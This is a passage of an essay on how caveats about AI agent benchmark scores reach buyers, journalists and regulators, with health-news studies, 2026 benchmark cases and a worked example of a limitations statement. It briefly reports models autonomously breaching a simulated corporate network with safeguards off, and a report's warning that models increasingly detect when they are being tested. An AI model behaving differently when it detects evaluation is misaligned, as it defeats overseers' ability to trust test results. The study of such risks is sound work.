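These readers were cautious about benchmark scores, but there is little sign that they learned this from limitations statements. One software developer distrusted MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, after going through its questions and finding many irrelevant or wrong. A researcher in medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models performed in clinical settings. An office manager has no such experience and depends much more on what the authors write.

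The interviewees were also better informed than most buyers. Hardy and colleagues recruited them by approaching experts, asking those experts to recommend others, and posting invitations on LinkedIn and X. None of the 19 was a journalist. The researchers also warn that the interviewees may have wanted to appear competent.

### Exaggeration and caveats in health news

Health research has the same problem of careful papers and short headlines, and much better data on it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories that covered them. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article did.

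| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell studies to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in science news was already in press releases that universities had approved, though people often blame journalists for it. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since some findings may tempt everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. Exaggeration also didn't clearly bring more coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

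*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) then reported a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Before each release went out, the researchers suggested one or both of two changes, or only a harmless synonym. The first change matched the strength of the headline and main claim to the evidence, so a release about a correlation would say that something "may" raise a risk. The second added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, such as one explaining that an observational study can't show that wine caused a higher risk of cancer. The press offices could refuse either change.

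Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of news stories when the researchers had offered one to press offices and in 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. An effect was hard to detect because many press offices had already begun to write such statements unprompted, while others declined the suggestion. About 40% of the press releases for which the researchers offered a statement contained one, compared with 17% of the others.

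Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by whether they contained a statement when journalists received them. A statement appeared in 20% of stories when the press release contained one, and in fewer than 1% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, so the two sets of press releases may have differed in other ways, but it fits the trial's main result. If a fifth of stories repeat a statement, adding it to another 23% of press releases should add it to another 4% to 5% of stories, and the trial found a difference of five percentage points.

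Four out of five stories left out a caveat that was in the press release, and journalists almost never added one of their own. A limitation stated only in a paper's appendix probably has very little chance of reaching a newspaper.

Cautious wording in the main claim did better. When a press release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. In the randomised comparison, the figures were 56% and 52%, a small difference that chance is unlikely to explain. A word such as "may" is short and part of the claim, so an editor who cuts a story from the bottom won't remove it.

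Journalists also add caution of their own. ZME Science (2022) describes a study of early coverage of COVID-19 preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), which found that half of the stories from digital outlets emphasised uncertainty. A journalist may know that a preprint is provisional without knowing what is wrong with a particular study. Similarly, a technology reporter may know that benchmarks are imperfect but not that a particular benchmark's grader passes agents that do nothing.

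### Whether caveats put people off

Authors and press officers may leave out caveats because they fear losing their audience. In the trial, 53% of press releases led to news coverage in the groups that were offered a statement about cause and effect, compared with 56% in the other groups, which is not a clear drop.

*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on how readers respond to caveats. In one experiment, 164 people read nine short stories, some with no caveat, some with a general one (more research is needed) and some with a specific reason for caution. They rated either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was, from 0 to 100. A general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and a specific one by about 19. Interest changed by less than half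 a point. In another experiment, caveats didn't make the stories seem harder to understand.

Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone reduces empathy, with the "caveat" that testosterone had also increased activity in a brain area whose function is debated. Such caveats don't limit the finding, but they still lowered perceived confidence by about six points. Readers were partly responding to the announcement of a limitation rather than to its content.

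Bott and colleagues see this as a reason to include caveats even when few readers will understand them. It also suggests a risk for benchmarks, because an office manager who needs to know which conclusion to avoid may read that an evaluation "has several limitations" and trust it a little less without learning whether the problem is the grader, the simulated calendar or the small number of tasks.

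In the last experiment, 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom had 40 minutes to decide which press releases deserved a story. Strong caveats, which said that the research couldn't show cause and effect, had no detectable effect on their choices. The students were much more likely to mention audience size, novelty or general appeal as reasons. They may be more tolerant of caveats than working editors, but their training doesn't seem to have taught them to reject a cautious story.

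### How far the health studies apply to AI

Technology journalists also work quickly and rely on text that others supply, so they are probably more likely to report a caveat if it is in the announcement, and even more likely if it is part of the claim.

The exact percentages from the health studies probably don't carry over to agent benchmarks. Those studies dealt with a few familiar faults, such as treating a correlation as a cause, whereas an agent benchmark may have a dozen unrelated ones. The announcement also often comes from someone other than the researchers. A university press office can ask the scientist to approve a sentence, but benchmark researchers have no say when an AI company includes a score on their benchmark in a product launch. And many people see AI results as a chart on social media, with no article attached.

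Bott and colleagues also measured how confident the researchers seemed to readers, not what readers would do. A buyer could notice that a benchmark paper's authors were cautious and still buy the agent.

### Three benchmarks and their headlines

Low scores can make misleading headlines as easily as high ones. Three benchmarks that made news in 2026 show how.

ShellBench, released on 24 November, has 100 tasks in untidy workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. The OpenClaw Foundation built it with several partners and ran 13 models in five scaffolds. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the best models completed about six tasks in ten. The article also gives the number of tasks, the cost per run and the main cause of failure, which was that agents left out important details they had usually already found.

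However, the article's account of repeated runs is easy to misread. It says that GPT-6 Astra completed 75% of tasks in one test but that the figure "dropped to 49%" when the test was repeated two more times, which sounds as if the agent got worse. The model's average score was 62.5%, about halfway between the two figures, so 75% is probably the share of tasks it passed at least once in three runs and 49% the share it passed every time. If so, the agent passed about a quarter of the tasks in some runs but not in others, and a buyer would be wrong to expect 75% on a good day and 49% on a bad one.

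Rubio-Licht also concludes that ShellBench shows how agents perform "in enterprise contexts". The foundation's chief architect, Vincent Koc, said that the focus was on everyday use, but expected agents that handle personal tasks well to be more effective in companies too. That may be right, but the scores don't test it. The article also reports that four open-source scaffolds did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Code. It doesn't point out that one of the four, OpenClaw, shares its name with the foundation that released the benchmark.

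AgentSWE, released in October by researchers at three Chinese institutions, tests coding agents on building or modifying other AI agents. The coding agent sees two examples, and the software it delivers is then tested on six new cases. The headline above Radar Digital's article *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* says that agents exceed 90 points on examples but fall to 9.9 on unseen tests. Both numbers are correct, but they cover only the 11 attempts that had scored at least 90 during development.

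The main test of building agents from scratch had 50 attempts. The average score was 11.2 out of 100, and 20 attempts scored zero. The programs that had looked best in development did no better on new cases than the average program. This is more useful to a buyer than the dramatic fall in scores, because it means that a good result on a couple of examples is almost no guide to how the finished software will perform.

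AgentSWE scored software that agents built. It didn't test whether agents lose nine-tenths of their ability whenever a task is new, which the headline could also suggest. Of the runs with available logs, 58% failed basic checks, mostly because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. One 2,073-line program recognised phrases from the two examples and failed on all six new requests. The article explains all this, and its second sentence limits the 9.9 to the 11 attempts, but people who share only the headline will leave these details out.

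The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of real freelance projects from 23 sectors, including video editing, architecture and jewellery design. Evaluators judge whether a client would pay for the agent's work. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the benchmark came out in late 2025. In June 2026, the best score was 4.17%. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) presented the results to personnel managers, few of whom need an agent for work such as jewellery design. The results don't show whether an agent that fails 96% of these projects would do well at sorting job applications.

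Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a contributor to the research, drew a more practical conclusion in the same article. Agents can speed up work that a person then reviews, perhaps cutting a 30-minute task to 10 minutes, but they can't yet be trusted with a whole project. The headline omits this advice, which is consistent with a score of 4%.

Low scores also go out of date quickly. The article says that the top score had "barely moved", and Sehwag didn't expect a rapid jump. The June leader used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The article links to a live leaderboard, but the 4% will stay in its text. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro went from 23% to 80% in eight months, so a reader who remembers a low score from last winter may greatly underestimate current agents.

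Authors can reduce this problem by putting a date and the name of the best agent in the sentence that gives the score. "In June 2026, the best of the agents tested completed 4% of projects" will stay true, but "AI agents can complete only 4% of projects" may be false within months.

### A cyber test with its conditions attached

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put the conditions of a test close to the result. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether AI models could break into it without human help. The two-sentence abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, then explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect public use. The introduction to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute's blog post for a wider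 audience, contains the same warning.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Three conditions affect what a reader can conclude:

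- **Safeguards off.** The test measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do. That is the right test for an institute that worries about somebody getting round the safeguards.
- **No active defenders.** No security team was watching the network. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, which might give a company with round-the-clock monitoring time to respond. A small firm that nobody monitors at night is closer to the test.
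- **A setup error.** A mistake in the configuration gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. The institute chose the other two conditions, but this one was an accident, and readers can allow for it only if they know how much the extra access helped.

Several outlets passed on the conditions. Constantin's article mentions the disabled safeguards directly below the headline and has a section on them and the configuration error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives all three conditions in its opening paragraph, then says the result doesn't mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. The summary of Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) makes clear that the network was simulated.

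Other headlines left out the context. Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) means that ChatGPT broke British security in five hours after experts had spent months building it. Someone who read only the headline could think the model had attacked real British defences. Naming ChatGPT makes the headline more misleading, because that is the product the public uses, with its safeguards on.

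Even Constantin's careful article has "five hours" in its headline, which was the time of the fastest of the 12 runs. That run cost about $50, while the median run took three times as long and cost $168. If a paper reports both figures, reporters will naturally choose the more exciting one, so authors should put the median first and label the other as the fastest run.

Other coverage also included the institute's caveats. The AI Security Institute's trends report states that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. After GPT-5.5 completed one of the earlier simulations in two of ten attempts, dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* repeated both points. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* likewise told readers that an earlier test had taken place under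 controlled conditions. These examples show that caveats sometimes reach readers, but they come from a handful of mostly specialist outlets, too few to estimate how often.

The conditions probably survived because they were short and answered a question readers would ask anyway, whether this could happen to them. A note about the correlation between two graders would have been less likely to survive.

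Officials also acted despite the caveats. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience. After the Claude Mythos Preview result in the spring, British ministers had written to businesses asking boards to make cybersecurity a priority. This is a reasonable way to use a result with known limits, because an organisation that improves its defences too early loses some money, whereas one that waits for proof from a real attack may lose much more. The same result would be poor evidence for a security company selling GPT-6.2 Astra as a tool for testing customers' networks, because its customers would get the model with safeguards on.

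### What official documents ask for

Officials get much of their information from reports and legal documents, which have more room for limitations than headlines do. The European Union's AI Act puts a general-purpose model under stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with suitable tools and methods, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so a benchmark score matters most when the European Commission wants to classify a model below that threshold or a company disputes its model's classification.

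The Act also requires companies with models in the stricter category to document how they evaluated those models, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. This documentation is for regulators, who can request it, so journalists and buyers may never see it.

The requirements for high-risk systems are closer to what a buyer needs. These systems include software that helps decide who is eligible for public benefits. The supplier's instructions must state how accurate the system is, by which measure, and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. An official considering an agent for benefit claims would therefore get the caveat with the product. But the accuracy figure has to come from a test, and no agent benchmark in the public-sector study by Rystrøm and colleagues met all of the study's criteria.

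The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies should show that their evaluations are valid inside and outside the test setting and that others could reproduce them. They should also provide at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples let a regulator see what a "pass" looked like, though they are too few to establish an error rate. For example, a regulator who saw five of the passing runs on τ-bench's impossible tasks might have noticed that the agent had never replied.

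In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in their results, share evaluation details, and qualify their claims so that they don't go beyond what was measured. Researchers who want authors to show validity or disclose their methods make similar demands.

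The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". It adds that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, which gives officials another reason for caution even if the tasks and grader are sound.

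Policy organisations repeat the warning. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with more than 40 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry. It concludes that if benchmark scores don't reliably predict how agents behave once deployed, it remains unclear what evidence a safety certificate could rest on.

Officials have therefore received the general warning in documents written for them, but it is much less certain that they hear about the faults of a particular benchmark. An official who has read that tests don't predict real use still can't tell whether a score of 60% on the office benchmark is slightly too high or meaningless. The policy staff who advised on Evaluation Cards wanted clear conclusions. A benchmark's authors can provide one by writing, for example, that no agency should use the score to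 approve an agent for decisions about individuals.

There is also no good evidence on whether any of these documents has changed a decision. To find out, researchers would have to follow specific purchasing or regulatory decisions and see which results the people making them used and what they knew about those results.

### When a seller turns a score into a promise

A company that sells an agent has more reason than a journalist to leave out caveats, and it knows more about the product. In its launch text for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists scores of 98% on a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on a puzzle benchmark and 100% on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. It then says the model handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment".

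Readers may take the benchmark scores as proof of the claim about professional work because the two appear close together. Yet GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of everyday office tasks on ShellBench. OpenAI could reply that no other model did better, which would make "unmatched" accurate on that benchmark. But an office manager wants to know whether the agent is good enough, and the best one available may not be. Hardy and colleagues' interviewees made the same distinction between relative and absolute performance.

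Authors can't approve every advertisement that quotes their benchmark, so the company that makes a claim has to bear most of the responsibility for it. US consumer law already works this way. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that independent testing on general-purpose content had found it only 53% accurate, little better than chance. It alleged that the tool's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado marketed it for a wide range of text.

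Under the final order, Workado can't claim that such a product is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It also has to keep that evidence and notify customers about the order.

The case involves a broad claim based on a narrow test, as often happens. A tool that is 98% accurate on one kind of text may be useless on another. But Workado sold a detector, not an agent, and the case ended in a settlement, so it doesn't establish how a court would treat a company that quotes somebody else's benchmark. It also concerned a specific number that testers could check, whereas a claim like "unmatched judgment" is much harder to disprove.

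A clear limitations statement could still matter in such a dispute. If a paper says that its score doesn't show that an agent is ready to handle real customers, a seller who cites the score as proof of readiness would struggle to claim credibly that it wasn't warned. That claim is more plausible if the paper says only that "further research is needed".

Authors are also responsible for how they publicize their work. If they describe a test with simulated customers as a measure of customer service in their title, abstract and posts, they are making the same broad claim as the seller, and a caveat near the end of the paper doesn't correct it. Buyers can ask the seller which tasks the score covers and what share of them the agent passed on every attempt. They can also ask the seller to put a success rate for their own work in the contract, which a seller who trusts the score should be willing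 to do.

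## How to write a limitations statement: a worked example

Buyers, journalists and officials can repeat a useful caveat only if the paper includes one. The main AI conferences ask about limitations when a team submits a paper, so most authors already have to write something. But their rules are clearer about where to discuss limitations than about what makes the discussion useful.

### What existing guidance requires

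The most practical resource is *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022), a set of exercises for researchers writing up their work, which takes about two hours. Authors first note where limitations may have come from, such as a lack of time, a failed experiment or a decision they made. They then fill in a worksheet with a row for each limitation, giving its type, its source, the alternatives they had and what different readers need to know. Finally, they draft the text, prioritizing the limitations that affect the findings most.

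For the office benchmark, one row could cover the simulated calendar, which contains every appointment. The type is fidelity (how well the test matches the real problem), and the source is a decision by the authors, since they could have left some appointments out, as many offices do. Readers need to know that agents may do worse where the calendar is incomplete.

Smith and colleagues developed the exercises with 30 researchers. More than half of those they interviewed raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected, and one listed only three or four per paper, partly for that reason. The exercises can help authors who don't know what to write, but they do little to ease that fear. There is also little evidence that the exercises work. Four researchers, all close collaborators or from the team's own institutions, tried a near-final version on a paper they were writing,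 and all four felt better prepared to write about its limitations.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the ACL conferences, the leading ones on language processing, rejects a paper without review if it has no section titled "Limitations". The section doesn't count towards the page limit, but authors can't use it to introduce new analysis or results. A team that has checked its grader therefore has to report the check in the main paper and refer back to it in the limitations section.

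The rule has almost certainly led more authors to write a limitations section. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) examined ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 15,944 papers accepted after the rule began in late 2022, only 95 lacked a separate limitations section, and 50 of those discussed limitations elsewhere in the paper. The study's totals imply that it found only about 220 to 260 such sections in papers from the five conferences before the rule.

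It is less clear that limitations sections are useful. *LimGen* (2024) reviewed 60 papers and found that many presented plans for future work as limitations. A buyer who reads about a plan to add more tasks doesn't learn what is wrong with the current score.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, changed its rules for benchmark papers in 2026. It now expects authors to explain what claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. Authors who release a dataset must also complete a standard set of metadata that covers uses they advise against, evidence that the data measures what they say it measures, and the uses for which they have and haven't established validity. Reviewers should report empty or placeholder answers, which can lead to rejection.

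These questions suit agent benchmarks well, but some authors may not have to answer them. NeurIPS exempts executable environments, which could include simulated offices, from its dataset-hosting rules.

All NeurIPS authors must also complete a checklist. In the 2024 version, reprinted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), they report whether their paper discusses its limitations. The checklist calls for the important ones to appear in the abstract or introduction. It encourages a separate limitations section but doesn't require one in the main text. Zhu and colleagues put theirs in an appendix.

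NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations. It is too early to know whether the 2026 rules have had any effect, because authors learned only in September which papers were accepted. There is some reason for caution, since *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found signs that authors reported their experiments more fully after NLP conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist, but that the improvement then stopped.

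### The model report on BIRD

Zhu and colleagues show what a full statement could look like in their sample report for BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries. The report covers all 13 reporting items on their checklist. They give the scores of a human expert (92.96%) and of an agent that does nothing (0%). They also disclose that 11.65% of the stored answers were wrong in a check of about 500 tasks.

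The report then estimates how much these wrong answers matter. If e is the share of wrong answers and p₀ is an agent's measured score, the formula is:

corrected score = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

The leading agent's score of 74.9% becomes 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or 69.1%, with a 95% interval from 66.8% to 71.4%. Because the agents' intervals overlap, the leader could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th. The report advises readers to use the interval and not to choose a model on the success rate alone. This helps readers much more than a warning that the data contains some errors.

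However, the formula assumes that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures are mistakes. That is doubtful, because when an agent fails a task whose stored answer is wrong, the agent's answer may be wrong too. The formula raises the score of the agent that does nothing from 0% to 11.65%. Authors who borrow the method should therefore check passes and failures separately. The checklist's creators wrote the report as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that the checklist has changed what other authors write.

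### Three scores for one agent

Suppose that a new agent, Agent C, attempts each of the 150 office tasks five times. The authors decided beforehand to use the first attempts for the main score, and Agent C passed 93 of them:

score = 93 / 150 = 62%

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 150) = 4.0 percentage points

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 54% to 70%. This calculation assumes the tasks are an independent random sample of a larger set of office tasks. But authors usually write the tasks themselves, and many are variations on one idea. If the tasks came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the standard error would be √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, times as large, and the interval would be about 49% to 75%.

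Both intervals also assume that the grader is always right. To test this, the authors pick 50 of the 93 passing runs at random and ask experienced office staff to review them. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. The staff find that 6 of the 50 are wrong, which is 12%:

corrected score = 0.62 × (1 − 0.12) = 54.6%

The 12% is an estimate from only 50 runs, so the corrected score is less certain than the original one. The relative standard errors are 6.4% for the original score and 5.2% for the share of passes that were right (0.88). Together they give the corrected score a relative standard error of √(6.4² + 5.2²), or about 8.3%, which is 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 46% to 63%. Because this interval extends below 50%, the authors can no longer write that Agent C completes more than half of tasks like these, as they could have before the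 review.

This correction assumes that the grader never failed a correct run. If 11 of the 57 failed runs were really successes, the two kinds of error would cancel and 62% would be about right. The BIRD formula would assume that 12% of the failures were mistakes too, which gives 59%. The authors could replace either assumption with evidence by reviewing some of the failed runs as well.

Agent C passed 60 tasks (40%) on all five attempts. An agent with an independent 62% chance of passing each attempt would pass all five on only 9% of tasks (0.62⁵), so Agent C is fairly consistent by comparison. But it later failed at least once on 33 of the 93 tasks it had passed the first time.

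Grading errors can distort this figure more, because a single wrong pass disqualifies a task. If the grader wrongly passes the same tasks every time, a 12% error rate leaves 60 × 0.88, or about 53 tasks (35%). If every pass has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, it leaves 60 × 0.88⁵, or about 32 tasks (21%). A review of first attempts can't show which estimate is closer. Unless the authors also review all five attempts on some of these tasks, they should describe the 40% as the share that the grader passed every time.

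### From an empty caveat to a useful one

Authors often write something like this:

> Our results may not generalise to other settings.

This is true of every benchmark. An office manager can't tell from it whether 62% is too high or too low, or what to do about it. A useful caveat names the flaw, its direction, its likely size and the conclusion it blocks:

> In a review of 50 passing runs, 6 contained errors that the grader missed. The 62% score is therefore probably about 7 points too high, and does not show that the agent completes more than half of tasks like these.

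There is some evidence that just listing weaknesses has little effect on readers' confidence. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read the abstract of a medical review with or without one or two sentences on its limitations. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the sentences and 4.6 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the example they published, the added text mentions small samples and poor study methods but not how far these might have distorted the result. The readers were experts who were already fairly sceptical. More specific wording may work better, especially for other readers, but the trial didn't test that.

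Authors often won't know how large a limitation's effect is. They can still state the effect's probable direction and what readers shouldn't conclude, as in these examples for Agent C.

| Flaw | Direction | Likely size | Conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results vary between attempts | One attempt overstates how many tasks the agent can repeat | 33 of 93 tasks passed at first, then failed at least once | "Staff can rely on Agent C for 62% of the tasks" |
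| No angry clients or ambiguous instructions | Probably too high for general office work | Unknown | "Agent C is a competent office assistant" |
| The calendar contains every appointment | Probably too high for offices that keep some on paper | Unknown | "Agent C will do this well in our office" |
| The agent can't ask staff for help | Probably too low for supervised work | Unknown | "Agent C would be no use to our staff" |

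### Model wording

Many readers will see only one part of a release, so each part has to make sense without the others. The abstract could include these sentences:

> In December 2026, Agent C passed 62% of 150 tasks in a simulated office (benchmark version 1.0) on its first attempt and 40% on all five attempts. Human review suggests that about 55% of its first attempts were correct. The benchmark does not test work with real staff, clients or records. An organisation would need a monitored trial to judge whether the agent is ready for use.

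The caption of the main figure has less space:

> This figure shows Agent C's results on 150 simulated office tasks (version 1.0, December 2026). The bars show the share of tasks it passed on the first attempt and the share it passed on all five attempts. The lines show 95% intervals, calculated as if the tasks were a random sample. The grader wrongly passed 6 of 50 reviewed runs, and the bars are not adjusted for this. The test involved no real offices, so finding out whether the agent is ready for use in a particular office would require a trial there.

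The authors should also put the first line inside the image as its title, in case somebody shares a screenshot.

The limitations section can give the reasoning, as long as the main paper reports the review of the grader:

> These results are for version 1.0, tested in December 2026. Agent C's score of 62% is probably too high, because staff reviewed 50 passing runs and found that 6 were wrong. The corrected score is about 55% (95% interval 46% to 63%), if the tasks are a random sample and the grader failed no correct runs. Because the interval extends below 50%, the result does not show that the agent completes more than half of tasks like these. The grader passed all five attempts at 60 tasks, but we have not checked all of those attempts, so the agent may have done fewer than 60 tasks correctly every time. The tasks include no angry clients, ambiguous instructions or missing calendar entries,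 so the score probably overstates how well the agent would work alone in a real office, but we do not know by how much. It may understate how useful the agent would be to staff who can answer its questions. To judge readiness, an organisation would need repeated results on its own tasks, the full cost of the work, the harm that errors cause and the share of errors that staff catch, followed by a monitored trial. We will record later corrections in the public error log.

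Officials need the practical conclusion first. A half-page summary could read:

> **Agent C: what this test means for your organisation**
>
> This result can help you decide whether Agent C is worth testing yourself, but it is not enough to approve the agent for unsupervised work or for decisions about individuals. Agent C attempted 150 office tasks in a computer simulation, such as moving a meeting and telling the people affected, and completed about 55% correctly on the first attempt. You may see a score of 62% elsewhere, which is higher because the automatic grader missed some mistakes. The agent does not always succeed twice at the same task. In five attempts, the grader passed it every time on only 40% of tasks, and the true figure may be lower. The test did not involve members of the public, case files or staff who checked the work. It does not show how much harm the agent's mistakes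 would do, what it would cost you, or whether it serves different groups equally well. Before you use the agent, we recommend deciding what results would be good enough, testing it several times on your own work, and measuring the cost and how many mistakes your staff catch. We then recommend a small trial that you can stop. This is version 1.0, December 2026, and any corrections are listed in the error log.

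The summary leaves out the 95% interval because the interval depends on a sampling assumption that would take too long to explain. An official who needs the interval can find it in the limitations section.

### How the four views would change the draft

People who want authors to show validity first would begin the abstract with 55% instead of 62%, since the authors know that 62% is probably too high. They would also want a review of failed runs before publication. They would check the benchmark's name too, because "Office Assistant Benchmark" suggests a much broader ability than "150 Simulated Scheduling and Messaging Tasks".

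Supporters of standard disclosure would keep the 62% figure, because other teams can reproduce it with the same grader and compare their own agents' results with it. They would add a link to a form with the versions of the model, scaffold and grader, the number of attempts, the tokens used and the records of all 750 runs. They would also want to know who reviewed the 50 runs and how often the reviewers disagreed.

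Someone who values a simple headline measure would find three percentages too many for the abstract. The authors could write "Agent C correctly completed about half of 150 simulated office tasks" and leave the exact figures to the caption. "About half" fits the corrected interval, and the sentence is short enough for people to repeat with the kind of task included. Researchers would still need the exact figures to compare Agent C with a similar agent.

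People who think deployment needs evidence beyond benchmarks care most about the summary for officials. They would ask the authors to publish the result for each task and describe the six errors that the grader missed. If the agent had deleted someone else's appointment in two of those cases, that would matter more to an office manager than the difference between 55% and 62%.
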